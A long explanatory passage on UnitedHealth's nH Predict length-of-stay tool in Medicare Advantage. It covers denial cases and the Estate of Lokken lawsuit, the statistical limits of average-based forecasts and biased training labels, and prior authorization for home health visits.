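UnitedHealth's statements about prior authorization differ slightly from those about continued stays. It says that medical directors have "never" relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorization, and that coordinators have not used the tool in any part of those reviews since May 2023, which implies that some did before then. The change came two months after STAT's investigation and a month after CMS published its rule on individual circumstances.

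The company says, in the present tense, that physicians make decisions about continued stays without relying on the tool. It also denies that nH Predict replaced their judgment in the past, but physicians could still have given its estimates some weight. The whole account rests on written declarations from two witnesses, Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler, which the patients' lawyers have not yet had a chance to challenge at trial.

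### How the estimate could still affect a denial

Even if medical directors never saw nH Predict's reports, the tool could affect when one of them reviewed Joan's case. Suppose it estimates 17 days, so her coordinator schedules a careful review for day 15. Joan is borderline that week, and the medical director decides that she no longer needs daily skilled care. If there had been no review until day 22, she would have had another week of coverage. The date matters much less for a patient who clearly needs the care or clearly doesn't.

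The tool could also influence which cases a medical director receives. People tend to follow a computer's suggestion (automation bias), so a coordinator who knows that Joan has passed her predicted date may doubt that she needs more time and refer a case the coordinator might otherwise have approved. If the estimate prompted the referral, it contributed to any denial that followed, even if the physician's reasons don't mention it.

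KFF Health News reported that patients, providers and advocates in several states had noticed coverage ending on the date the tool predicted, a pattern that has made many people suspicious. Some matches would occur because coordinators schedule reviews around the estimate, and others because the estimate was right. A matching date is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer deferred to the tool, though it is stronger evidence if the patient's chart clearly supported a different date.

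### Denials that matched or cited the estimate

Two days before Security Health Plan, Frances Walter's insurer, issued its denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in the physician assessment of her case and asserted that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Notes from that month, June 2019, recorded her pain at the top of the scale and showed that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

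The physician may have cited the estimate without relying on it, and naviHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool to make coverage determinations. Still, the physician had at least seen the estimate when deciding the case, and he chose to mention it. The case is also limited as evidence against UnitedHealth, because it shows what one naviHealth physician did before the company began working for UnitedHealthcare and almost a year before UnitedHealth bought it.

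Dolores Millam's case involved UnitedHealthcare. She broke her leg in 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on August 3, with orders from her doctor to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. Records that Ross and Herman obtained show a predicted stay of 15 days, until about August 18. Notice that payment had ended came a couple of days later, when staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift and she needed help around the clock. She lost two appeals, and an outside review organization found no medical issue that required daily skilled nursing. In November a judge disagreed and ordered full payment for the stay, which had cost almost $40,000.

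The six-week order alone did not settle the question, because some people can keep weight off a leg at home. But it was specific to Millam, and her memory problems made it unsafe for her to live independently. A reviewer who relied on the 15-day figure could have missed both facts. The public record does not show whether her reviewer did.

KFF Health News reported that Security Health Plan moved to end coverage for Ken Drost, an 87-year-old recovering from hip surgery, after the 16 days that naviHealth had predicted. He needed help to get out of bed and to walk, so he stayed another week at a cost of $2,624. He lost two appeals, and the insurer agreed to pay just before the hearing on his third.

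Judith Sullivan, a 76-year-old UnitedHealthcare member, was recovering from major surgery in a nursing facility. When her coverage ended, she could walk only a few feet with help and had a wound that needed a new dressing daily. Neither the notice nor her nH Predict report mentioned the wound or the stairs to her front door. She stayed 18 more days and owed more than $10,000. She lost her first two appeals, and an administrative law judge then ruled for UnitedHealthcare, although the company had sent nobody to the hearing.

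These cases reached the press largely through patients' lawyers and facilities that objected to the denials, so they cannot show how common such problems are. A report that omits important facts is a bad basis for a decision, but as Sullivan's case shows, an independent judge can still find that the patient did not qualify.

Some of the rigidity that providers complain about may not come from nH Predict. Christina Zitting, who directs case management at a Texas hospital, wrote to federal regulators that naviHealth would not approve skilled nursing for anyone who could walk at least 50 feet, even a person with poor balance who lived alone. If she was right, reviewers were applying a simple cutoff that a company could enforce without software.

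Patients have also had trouble finding out what the tool predicted. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, told STAT that she often found the tool's report only after filing a legal complaint. naviHealth said it routinely shared the findings with doctors and patients, though not necessarily the report itself. A doctor who knows only the predicted date can object to it but can't check whether the tool compared her patient with similar patients.

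### An alleged target of 1 percent

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep SNF stays within 1 percent of the length nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated. They rely on a November 2023 STAT investigation that drew on staff accounts. UnitedHealth denies the allegations.

Such a target would make more sense for a group of patients than for each one, since one percent of a 17-day estimate is about four hours and coverage comes in whole days. If the estimates for a coordinator's patients added up to 1,000 days, their actual stays would have to total between 990 and 1,010. She could give Joan and one other patient five extra days each. After that, she would have to offset every extra day by shortening another patient's stay.

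If the allegation is true, it would explain how an estimate could control coverage even though coordinators cannot deny it. Coordinators lengthen stays by approving more days, but one who had used up her margin would have a reason to refer cases to the medical directors instead. The directors would then receive more cases to deny, though a physician would still decide each denial.

A company could also have good reasons to compare stays with estimates. If one coordinator's patients all stay much longer than expected, she may be starting discharge planning too late. But it matters how the company treats a coordinator who can justify the extra days from the patient's chart. The plaintiffs say employees faced discipline whether or not the care was justified. They make the fullest version of this claim "upon information and belief," a phrase lawyers use when their clients believe something but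 do not claim to know it firsthand. Personnel records and testimony from coordinators would be much better evidence.

### A denial rate that more than doubled

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported these figures in October 2024, and the patients' lawyers cite them in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) as a sign of nH Predict's effect. An increase that large suggests an important change in how the insurer reviewed care, but it doesn't show that the tool was the cause.

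- UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict at the same time. The new contractor also brought its own staff, training and procedures, any of which could have raised denials.
- The change came on July 1, 2019. The 2019 figure therefore covers six months before it and six months after, and is a poor baseline.
- The company approved other review software in the same period, including Machine Assisted Prior Authorization.
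- The rate is for post-acute care in general, which includes more than SNFs. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge accepted for the time being that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for IRFs or LTCHs, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against the company's declaration.
- The pandemic began in 2020 and changed which patients went to hospitals and nursing facilities. Plans may have received different kinds of requests as a result.

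The subcommittee also focused on prior authorization, while most of the named plaintiffs complain about stays that ended too soon. A rise in refused admissions would therefore be only indirect evidence about decisions made during a stay.

To isolate the tool's effect, a researcher would need a situation in which its use changed and little else did. May 2023 may come closest, since coordinators reportedly stopped using it for prior authorization while the contractor stayed the same. If refusals of SNF admission then fell sharply, the tool would look more responsible for the earlier increase. But CMS had just issued stricter rules, and reviewers may have been preparing for them, which could also explain a drop. naviHealth worked for several insurers, and if they adopted the tool at different times, comparing their denial rates could provide a better test.

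### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*

Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He has since died, and his estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit that began in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that his UnitedHealthcare plan ended coverage of his care after about 19 days and that the others faced similar cutoffs, most of them after 8 to 14 days. These periods are shorter than the average of about 31 days in traditional Medicare, but people who sue over denied care are not typical patients. A short stay also does not show what nH Predict predicted for that person.

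The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who bought a Medicare Advantage plan from the defendants and had benefits denied because of nH Predict since November 14, 2019. On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the Medicare Act preempts them. To decide those claims, he would have had to rule on matters such as whether patients were entitled to more benefits and whether the clinical decisions were reasonable.

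Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to undermine the contract's purpose. Both depend on the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a plan's terms. In it, UnitedHealthcare told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The judge can compare that statement with what the company did without deciding whether any patient needed more care. In June 2025 he confirmed that the contract claims are limited to breaches of the Evidence of Coverage documents.

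The case is therefore narrower than much of the publicity about it. Even if the plaintiffs win, the court will not have decided that Lokken needed a longer stay or that UnitedHealth violated CMS's rules. The two sides also disagree about what would count as a breach. For UnitedHealth, the question is whether it used nH Predict in place of physicians, and it can point to a medical director for each denial. The plaintiffs argue that the company made employees follow the tool's recommendations instead of exercising independent judgment. On their theory, a physician's signature would not be enough if he only confirmed a result the tool had already produced.

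UnitedHealth asked to begin with a limited stage of discovery, the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other. That stage would have covered only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs much of what they had requested, with important exceptions.

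| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | It need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | SNF policies, procedures and training since January 2017 | Policies for IRFs and LTCHs |
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and its use; names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and medical guidelines |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of post-acute coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
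| Denials | Names of reviewers in the cases of 300 potential class members | Names of reviewers for the whole class |
| Finances | Projected post-acute savings and related records from the purchase of naviHealth | Overall value, revenue and profits |
| Oversight | Records of government investigations into AI and post-acute care, and of the company's AI Review Board on nH Predict | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

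The staff records bear most directly on the alleged 1 percent target, because coordinators' evaluations should show whether UnitedHealth scored them on how closely stays matched the estimates. The judge also ordered documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to supplant physicians' decisions. Excluding the data and rules is reasonable in a case about who made the decisions, but without them the plaintiffs will find it hard to test whether the tool matched patients sensibly, and its accuracy will remain largely unexamined.

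Judge Elkins expressly left open whether naviHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage determinations. She cited the Senate figures to explain why documents from before July 2019 were relevant, but made no finding about what caused the increase. Outsiders may learn little from the documents because discovery materials will not be public, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff noted in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

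The plaintiffs have since argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their plans because they did not get the review process they had been promised. UnitedHealth Group responded in August with its *Defendants Motion to Amend* (2026), which sought to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine. That doctrine generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would effectively change a price filed with a regulator, and Medicare Advantage insurers submit their bids to CMS. The plaintiffs objected that the defense came more than a year after the deadline. Judge Elkins allowed it on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

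In its new answer, filed on September 4, UnitedHealth again denied the central allegations and pointed out that the court has not certified a class, so the plaintiffs cannot yet represent other members. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification and requires the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may move, because the judge told both sides in September to propose changes to the remaining deadlines.

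Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer that hired naviHealth, faces a similar proposed class action. Its members filed *Barrows v. Humana* in a federal court in Kentucky in December 2023, alleging that the insurer used nH Predict to override their doctors and cut off post-acute care. A decision in *Lokken* would not bind the Kentucky court, and any contract claim there would depend on what Humana promised in its own plan documents about who makes coverage decisions.

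## Why a typical length of stay does not settle one patient's case

The lawsuits over nH Predict may never establish how accurate its forecasts are. But even a forecast that is exactly right for the average patient with a broken hip can be wrong by weeks for Joan Pruitt, because people with the same diagnosis need very different amounts of care.

### What separates patients with the same diagnosis

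In *Comparing post-acute rehabilitation use, length of stay, and outcomes*, Kumar, Rahman and colleagues (2018) measured skilled nursing facility stays after hip fracture. Medicare Advantage patients stayed 36.9 days on average, but half left within 25 days. The standard deviation, which measures how widely stays spread around the average, was 37.9 days, slightly more than the average. The researchers followed patients for up to 180 days, so some of the longest stays probably belong to people who had become long-term residents and no longer needed skilled care. Even so, recoveries from hip fracture vary widely.

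Other illnesses account for part of the variation in length of stay. In *Assessment of Differences in Inpatient Rehabilitation Services for Length of Stay*, which covers IRFs, patients with major additional illnesses stayed about a day and a half longer on average than patients with none. They also gained nearly six points less on average on the FIM, a scale of how independently a person moves and manages daily tasks. The difference in days is small compared with the variation between individual patients.

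Cognition matters because recovery from a fracture involves learning. A patient with poor memory may walk well beside a therapist and then get up alone at night without her walker. Some patients also become confused for the first time after surgery or an infection, when the admission record is already complete.

A reopened wound, a fall, or pain that keeps a patient out of therapy for three days can change the course of a stay at any point. Ross and Herman reported that Frances Walter, whose stay the tool estimated at 16.6 days, was allergic to pain medicine. Staff could record the allergy on the first day but could learn only over the following weeks how much it would slow her recovery.

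Walter was also due to return to an apartment where she lived alone. Joan has stairs at home and no one to help her on them. These facts affect what a therapist still has to teach each woman and whether care at home is feasible, though they do not by themselves entitle either woman to SNF coverage.

A model built by the actuarial firm Milliman illustrates the limits of ordinary insurance data. In *Variation in skilled nursing facility practice patterns*, Fitch, Broulette and colleagues (2024) estimated expected SNF stays from patients' age, sex, race, Medicaid eligibility, diagnoses, earlier use of care and details of the hospital stay, including days in intensive care. The model included indicators for Alzheimer's disease and cognitive disability, but nothing about stairs or helpers at home, or about what happened after admission. These omissions were reasonable for comparing facilities.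 nH Predict reportedly also uses living situation and physical function, but "lives alone" could describe a woman whose daughter is next door or one whose nearest relative is 800 miles away.

| Source of variation | What admission data may show | What they miss, or what changes later |
|---|---|---|
| Other illnesses | Diagnoses and recent hospital stays | How stable each condition is this week |
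| Cognition | A diagnosis of dementia | Whether she remembers safety instructions; new confusion |
| Complications | Problems that began in the hospital | Later infections, falls, wounds and pain |
| Stairs | Usually nothing | How many there are, and whether she can live on one floor |
| Help at home | Sometimes whether she lives alone | Who can come, how often, and whether they can lift her |

### A forecast that is right on average

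This illustrative example uses Walter's 16.6 days as the average need in a large group of similar patients and assumes a standard deviation of 70 percent of that average, or 11.6 days. It also assumes that needed stays follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the stay follows a bell curve. That shape suits lengths of stay because none can be below zero, most are moderate, and a few are very long.

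1. The spread of the logarithms, σ, comes from the 70 percent figure: σ² = ln(1 + 0.70²) = ln(1.49) ≈ 0.399, so σ ≈ 0.631.
2. Their center, μ, comes from the average: μ = ln(16.6) − σ²/2 ≈ 2.809 − 0.199 = 2.610. The median stay is therefore e^2.610, or about 13.6 days.
3. Day 17 lies (ln 17 − μ)/σ = (2.833 − 2.610)/0.631 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations above the center. About 36 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point.
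4. Day 30 lies (3.401 − 2.610)/0.631 ≈ 1.25 standard deviations above the center, with about 10 percent of the curve beyond it.

More than a third of these patients still need care after day 17, and about one in ten still need it after day 30, even though the tool predicts the average stay exactly. About 62 percent of patients need less than 16.6 days, and the tool's overestimates for them cancel out its underestimates for the others. Only about 22 percent need a stay within three days of the forecast.

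Patients who pass the day-17 forecast usually need more than a day or two of extra care, and on average they need about 11 more days. If a plan stopped paying for everyone on day 17, it would refuse nearly a quarter of all the days the group needs. For a patient who still needs care on day 17, the same distribution gives a new forecast of about day 28, so the original estimate is out of date by the time the plan would use it to end her coverage.

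The 70 percent is a guess. In the table, the average stays at 16.6 days and only the spread changes.

| Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Still need care after day 17 | Still need care after day 30 | Average further need of those past day 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.0% | 4.2% | 6 days |
| 70% | 36.2% | 10.5% | 11 days |
| 100% | 32.8% | 13.0% | 16 days |

A more precise tool shortens the overruns but slightly raises the share of patients who outlast the forecast, because with less spread the median moves closer to the average. A plan could cut off fewer people by choosing a later cutoff, such as day 30, but if it relied on the date alone, it would also pay for many days that nobody needed.

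Recorded stays vary more than the example assumes. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* (Roy, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average SNF stay in one large group of Medicare Advantage patients in 2021 was 21.5 days, with a standard deviation of 21.8. That group includes every diagnosis. A tool that uses a patient's diagnosis and function should predict stays more accurately, but a vendor would have to show how much more accurately with its own results.

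### Days given are not days needed

The example assumed that the tool had learned how many days patients need, but no database records that. The outcome that a machine learning model learns to predict is called its label. The label available here is the number of days that patients stayed or that somebody paid for, which depends only partly on recovery.

The timing of discharges is the clearest sign that length of stay reflects more than recovery. Fitch and colleagues plotted 627,095 traditional Medicare stays at 5,545 facilities, for patients admitted between September 2022 and September 2023. Discharges jumped at 7, 14, 20, 28 and 100 days. Recovery alone would not explain the peaks at whole weeks, which Milliman attributes to facilities that review the need for care once a week. The peaks at 20 and 100 days match the start of patients' daily charges and the end of Medicare coverage. *Variability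 in average length of stay for skilled nursing facilities* (Fitch, Broulette and King, 2021) found peaks on the same days in data from 2017 and 2018.

A patient who went home on day 20 may have been ready on day 16, or she may have needed another week that she couldn't afford. The record shows discharge on day 20 in both cases, and a model trained on it learns to predict that length of stay.

Other evidence shows how easily financial incentives can change these figures. Some Medicare Advantage plans began to charge patients from the first day in an SNF, and *First-dollar cost-sharing for skilled nursing facility care in medicare advantage plans* compared their members with members of other plans. Relative to the comparison group, members facing the new charge used 87 fewer SNF days a year for every 100 who had been hospitalized. Their need for skilled care probably did not fall at the same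 time.

The "typical" stay a tool finds for a broken hip also depends on which type of insurance the patients in its records had. The hip fracture patients in traditional Medicare stayed 44.7 days on average, nearly eight days longer than those in Medicare Advantage, and the gap was still more than five days after Kumar and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients and the facilities. The age of the records matters too. Among the traditional Medicare patients whom Roy and colleagues studied, average SNF stays fell from 35.5 days in 2015 to 26.2 in 2021. Medicare changed its payment formula in October 2019 so that the daily rate falls as a stay goes on, and the pandemic began soon afterward.

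Some stays are short because they went badly. A patient who returns to the hospital on day 9 has a nine-day stay, and so does one who recovers and goes home that day. Unless the developer separates the two cases, a model will count the first as evidence that similar patients need little care.

Missing records are a smaller problem. Yun and Kosar (2024), in *Examining the Completeness of Medicare Advantage Encounter Data*, checked skilled nursing facilities' admission assessments against the service records that plans send to Medicare. In 2019, only about 82 percent of the assessments had a matching record, up from 75 percent in 2016. A tool built from those records would miss nearly one stay in five, and the missing stays may differ from the rest. A company that manages stays itself may hold more complete data.

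Past stays can still help a discharge planner judge when to start asking about stairs, but they are a weak measure of medical necessity.

### What happened to stays in Michigan

A plan that brings in a prediction vendor can change how long people stay. Marr and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when a software vendor began working with Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. According to a press account of the study, stays became 12.6 percent shorter and stays of more than 30 days fell by 55.8 percent.

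The second figure is more informative because it suggests that the reductions came largely from the longest stays. If the vendor had shortened every stay in the illustrative distribution by 12.6 percent, the number beyond 30 days would have fallen by only about a third, rather than by more than half. An inattentive facility can waste the most days in the longest stays, but these also include the patients with the worst complications and the least help at home, the one in ten of the worked example. Both figures concern only days, so they can't show which patients lost coverage or how they did afterward.

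The vendor was probably naviHealth. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan (2022) said naviHealth managed post-acute authorizations for the insurer's Medicare Advantage members. If so, the estimate reflects naviHealth's whole operation, not nH Predict alone.

In July 2024 Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan announced that naviHealth, by then renamed Home & Community Care, would stop managing these authorizations and that the insurer would take over. Fifteen months later, in a notice to providers titled *The average length of stay at most skilled nursing facilities has increased* (2025), the insurer described the rise over the previous six months as significant and said it was looking for ways to return stays to "more appropriate levels."

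Stays may have grown longer after the vendor left because it had been keeping them short. But the notice gives no figures or cause, and the insurer may have received sicker patients or reviewed cases differently in 2025. The notice also doesn't explain how the insurer knows which level is appropriate. The lower average under the vendor is no better a measure of what patients need than the higher average that followed.

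### The case for managing stays

Plans have good reason to question long stays. Milliman adjusted each facility's average stay for the patients it admitted, and large differences remained. The adjusted averages ranged from 15.2 to 35.9 days among the 20 busiest SNFs in the Baltimore area (2021 paper) and from 15.8 to 31.9 days among 25 SNFs in the Chicago area (2024 paper). If Joan's stay could double depending on which facility admitted her, some of those days probably reflect the facility's practices.

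Longer stays were not reliably associated with better results, either. The Chicago facility with the shortest adjusted stays sent the smallest share of patients straight back to the hospital, 6.1 percent, compared with 27 percent at the facility with the longest stays.

Milliman concludes that practice patterns drive the differences and recommends reviewing patients more often than weekly. It could adjust only for what was in its data, so a facility that takes more patients without a caregiver may look inefficient when it isn't. The firm also sells advice to the plans that would act on its findings. Still, missing information about stairs at home and help from relatives is unlikely to explain a twofold gap between facilities in the same city. More frequent review would also suit patients as well as payers if someone examined the patients.

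The best evidence that shorter stays can be safe comes from Roy and colleagues, who used records of nearly 7.3 million hospitalizations from 2015 and 2021. Directly comparing patients in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare would be misleading, because people choose their coverage and may switch when they become ill. The researchers instead made use of Medicare Advantage's growth between those years. They looked for 2021 members who resembled people in traditional Medicare in 2015 and who would probably have stayed there without that growth. They then compared changes over time in this group with changes among similar people who remained in traditional Medicare.

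Medicare Advantage was associated with SNF stays 6.3 days shorter. Over the 100 days after leaving the hospital, its members did slightly better on the main outcomes:

- Readmission to the hospital was 1.5 percentage points less likely.
- Death was 0.3 points less likely.
- Patients spent 1.9 more days in the community, meaning outside hospitals and SNFs.

Improvement in basic activities such as dressing was also 2.7 points more likely among SNF patients. The results were similar when the researchers used 2019 instead of 2021, so the pandemic is an unlikely explanation.

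Other research has mostly had similar findings. Vincent Mor, the hip fracture study's senior author, said in Brown University's *More post-acute care isn’t always better, study finds* (2018) that traditional Medicare patients got more therapy over more days with "no difference in benefit." He was speaking of otherwise healthy patients, and added that nobody knew whether 15, 20 or 25 days was best. In Ohio, a policy change let state retirees leave a previously mandatory Medicare Advantage plan. Those who moved to traditional Medicare were more likely to go to an IRF, but Healthcare Dive reported no change in readmissions or deaths within 30 days. *Medicare Advantage enrollment and outcomes of post-acute nursing home care* found that, for people with dementia, the growth of private plans from 2012 to 2019 brought modestly more successful discharges home and no other improvement.

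The Pennsylvania comparison has weak points. Even after matching, the earlier and later Medicare Advantage groups were quite different in some respects. For instance, 44 percent of the 2015 group also had Medicaid, compared with 21 percent of the 2021 group. When the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated reduction in SNF stays shrank from 8.3 days to 6.3, but the adjustment may not account for the whole difference between the groups.

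The study also began measuring only when patients left the hospital. MedPAC (2026) found that hospital stays were 19.6 percent longer in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare for patients seeking SNF care, compared with 4.9 percent longer for those going home to look after themselves. Patients may therefore spend some of the days that plans save in SNFs in the hospital instead, and families may provide the care on others. Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, acknowledged in its research summary that incentives to reduce post-acute care shift work to unpaid relatives and friends.

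On balance, the evidence suggests that many traditional Medicare patients stay longer than they need to, and that plans can shorten stays without measurable harm to their members as a group. But this does not settle Joan's appeal, which is about one patient's care.

### What group results can show about one denial

Roy and colleagues compared two kinds of insurance but did not compare patients whose coverage a plan had ended with similar patients whose coverage continued. Medicare Advantage plans also use selected networks of facilities, charges to patients and care coordination, and the researchers wrote that it was unclear which of these had shortened stays. If a plan achieved good results through better discharge planning, those results would not help justify a mistaken denial.

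The study also underrepresents the patients most at risk. It excluded hospital stays longer than 30 days and anyone who had been in a hospital or SNF, or had received home health care, in the 100 days before the hospital stay. It had little information on caregivers. The researchers warned that the findings might not apply to patients with high needs. For example, a frail man on his third hospital stay in three months might need care for longer than predicted, but the study would have excluded him.

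Even for patients who are in the data, a favorable average is compatible with many wrong denials and serious harm to a minority. The readmission rate covers all 1.08 million people in the 2021 Medicare Advantage group, but only about 175,000 of them (16 percent) went to an SNF. Suppose that plans wrongly cut off 5 percent of the SNF patients, and that one in five of those people returned to the hospital as a result. These two rates are invented, but they would mean about 1,750 avoidable readmissions. The overall rate would rise by 0.16 percentage points, and the study would still have found fewer readmissions in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare.

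The study would miss some harms entirely. Its measure of daily activities recorded only whether a patient could manage each one independently, so someone who went from needing two helpers in the bathroom to needing one would not count as improved, though the change might decide whether her husband could look after her. The study did not measure pain or what patients thought of their own recovery, and its health outcomes would not capture financial harm, such as a bill for 18 days of care.

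Averages don't settle a case for patients and facilities either. A doctor can't show that Joan needs a 25th day by citing the average stay in traditional Medicare, which is about a month. In KFF Health News' *Nursing Home Surprise*, Dr. Rajeev Kumar, a vice president of a society for long-term care practitioners, said that disagreements between insurers and nursing home medical teams had increased. The practitioners he represents see the patients, but many work in facilities that earn more when patients stay. When a team disagrees with a forecast, the team may know about a fall the night before, or the facility may be slow to discharge people.

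Group data can help a plan decide which facilities and reviewers to examine. It should question a facility whose adjusted stays are twice as long as its neighbors', or a reviewer whose denials cluster on predicted dates. But to decide Joan's case, someone has to find out whether she can climb her stairs safely, whether she still needs a therapist to learn how, and whether anyone will be there if she falls.

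## How home health visits are authorized and reviewed

The first professional to see Joan Pruitt's stairs is usually a nurse or therapist visiting from a home health agency. Thomas and colleagues reported that in 2024, 90 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees were in plans that required prior authorization for home health. A plan that decides before the first visit has to rely on what the hospital or nursing facility wrote about her.

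### From the order to the next block of visits

A course of home health starts with an order, normally from a physician. The patient's plan can refuse to cover the service or refuse the agency chosen to provide it. One plan executive told Thomas and colleagues that he "promptly and happily" denies requests from agencies that are not his first choice for a patient, and offers another agency. His reason was clinical, since some agencies provide respiratory care only occasionally, but changing agencies can still delay the first visit. Waiting for the plan's answer can also delay care. An agency leader described patients who were ready to go home but spent several more days in the hospital because of that wait.

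Once home visits begin, a registered nurse or qualified therapist completes the Outcome and Assessment Information Set (OASIS), a standardized assessment that federal rules require. It records the patient's mobility, ability to manage daily tasks, wounds, medicines and living situation. The assessor also checks that the patient is homebound and needs skilled care.

OASIS is the best standard record of a home health patient, but payment incentives can bias it, as they can other post-acute assessments. Through 2019, Medicare used 153 payment groups, based on patients' clinical and functional status and the services they were likely to need (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2025, *Overlapping Policy Interventions*).

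The agency uses the assessment to write a plan of care that sets out which professionals will visit and how often. A physician or other approved clinician must sign it, whether or not an insurer has authorized the care. Leaders of both health plans and agencies complained about this step, which can delay the start of care even when the insurer does not. One agency turns away certain doctors' patients because those doctors never complete the paperwork.

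The plan then authorizes a first block of visits, and it can shrink the care in three ways:

- **Number.** Medicare Advantage plans don't have to follow traditional Medicare's 30-day payment periods, so a block can be any size.
- **Type.** One agency leader complained of a plan that allowed only three physical therapy visits and one nursing visit. A patient with that block has no occupational therapist to work on bathing, however well the physical therapy goes.
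- **Timing.** If Joan's nurse and therapist together visit three times a week, six visits last two weeks. The agency must then win approval for more or leave a gap.

To get more visits approved, the agency sends evidence from the visits it has already made. Cigna's 2018 instructions for myNEXUS, a contractor that manages home health for insurers, asked for a clinical summary form and a doctor's orders. By this stage the reviewer can learn a great deal about the patient from the records, but she can also misread them. An agency leader said that one plan refused care to patients who could walk 50 or 100 feet because it considered them no longer homebound. A patient who can walk that far indoors may still need considerable effort to get down her front steps.

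### Two broken hips, one score

Hospital records describe a patient who has wide doors, handrails and staff to bring her pills. As with nursing facility stays, these records can miss a caregiver's limits or a wound that opens later. A nurse who checks the kitchen cabinet may find that the patient is taking both an old prescription and the one that replaced it. Memory problems also show more clearly at home, where nobody prompts her. People with dementia make up more than a third of home health users and typically need longer and more intensive care, according to *Home Health Value-Based Purchasing and Postacute Home Health Visits Among Older Adults*.

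Suppose Joan and another invented patient, Carl Benning, go home on the same day. Both have a repaired hip fracture and the same mobility score, which means they can walk indoors with a walker while someone watches. Their plan authorizes six visits for each before anyone has seen either home, but the visits they need are quite different.

| | Carl | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Home | One floor, walk-in shower | Bedroom and bathroom upstairs |
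| Help | Daughter lives with him and can supervise his exercises | Lives alone |
| Wound at first visit | Closed and dry | Open at one end and draining |
| Medicines | Daughter fills a pill box | Taking two blood thinners, one of which the hospital had stopped |
| Physical therapy visits | 4 | 8 |
| Nursing visits | 1 | 5 |
| Occupational therapy visits | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 15 |

Six visits are enough for Carl, but Joan needs nine more than that. If the plan authorized the average of their needs, 10.5 visits, Carl would get four or five too many and Joan four or five too few. To authorize the right number for each, the plan would have to learn how the two differ.

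Joan qualifies for extra nursing visits because her open wound and risk of bleeding require a nurse's judgment. Living alone would not have qualified her by itself. Under the rules on individual evidence, her plan also could not justify the six visits by citing what hip fracture patients generally use.

Some health plans avoid much of the problem by letting the agency assess the patient first and then approving the plan of care it writes. One agency leader called this "rubber stamping." The health plan then has good information but has to trust an agency with a financial interest in the decision.

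### What plans and agencies told interviewers

Thomas and colleagues conducted their 44 interviews between March 2023 and June 2024, focusing on six markets where Medicare Advantage is common. They spoke to 18 leaders from 14 plans, five from companies that manage post-acute care for plans, and 21 from 19 home health agencies. The plans covered more than 20 million people, over 62 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollment. The researchers chose some participants deliberately and found others through referrals, so the interviews can show the range of practices but not how common each one is. They did not interview patients or the staff who review requests all day.

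Plans and agencies both found authorization burdensome. Both had hired and trained staff for it, and some plans had placed nurses in hospitals to speed it up. One agency had outsourced the work after finding it "a nightmare" to do itself.

Plan leaders disagreed about whether the work was worthwhile. One cited cost, and a management company leader said there were too many "bad actors" among providers to give up repeat authorizations. Another plan leader described the process as a supportive check-in that closes gaps in care. A fourth avoided authorizations because he or she considered them a crude tool, and monitored agencies in other ways. An executive whose plan reviewed everything wanted to stop. He would let agencies provide a set number of visits after notifying the plan and review only requests beyond that, but he hadn't decided whether the number should be eight, ten or twelve. With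 a threshold of eight, Carl would finish his care without a review, and Joan's review would come when her agency had notes from eight visits to send.

Plan and agency leaders disagreed most about the management companies. Some plan leaders said the companies improved the process. Many agency leaders saw them as another layer of review that cost money and slowed care, though a few thought they were getting better. Plans and their contractors also favored online portals, which they said made decisions faster and more consistent. But some agencies had to use ten or more portals, so consistency within one was little help to them.

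Agency leaders said that authorization harmed patients. They described people waiting at home in pain, and one called it "simple math" that patients whose payers required authorization got fewer visits and had worse results. Other research finds that Medicare Advantage patients receive fewer home visits than people in traditional Medicare, but studies conflict on whether they do worse. Agencies also have an interest in more visits. Their accounts of delay are more convincing than their accounts of outcomes, because an agency knows when it requested authorization and when the plan answered, while a fair comparison of outcomes has to account for differences between patients.

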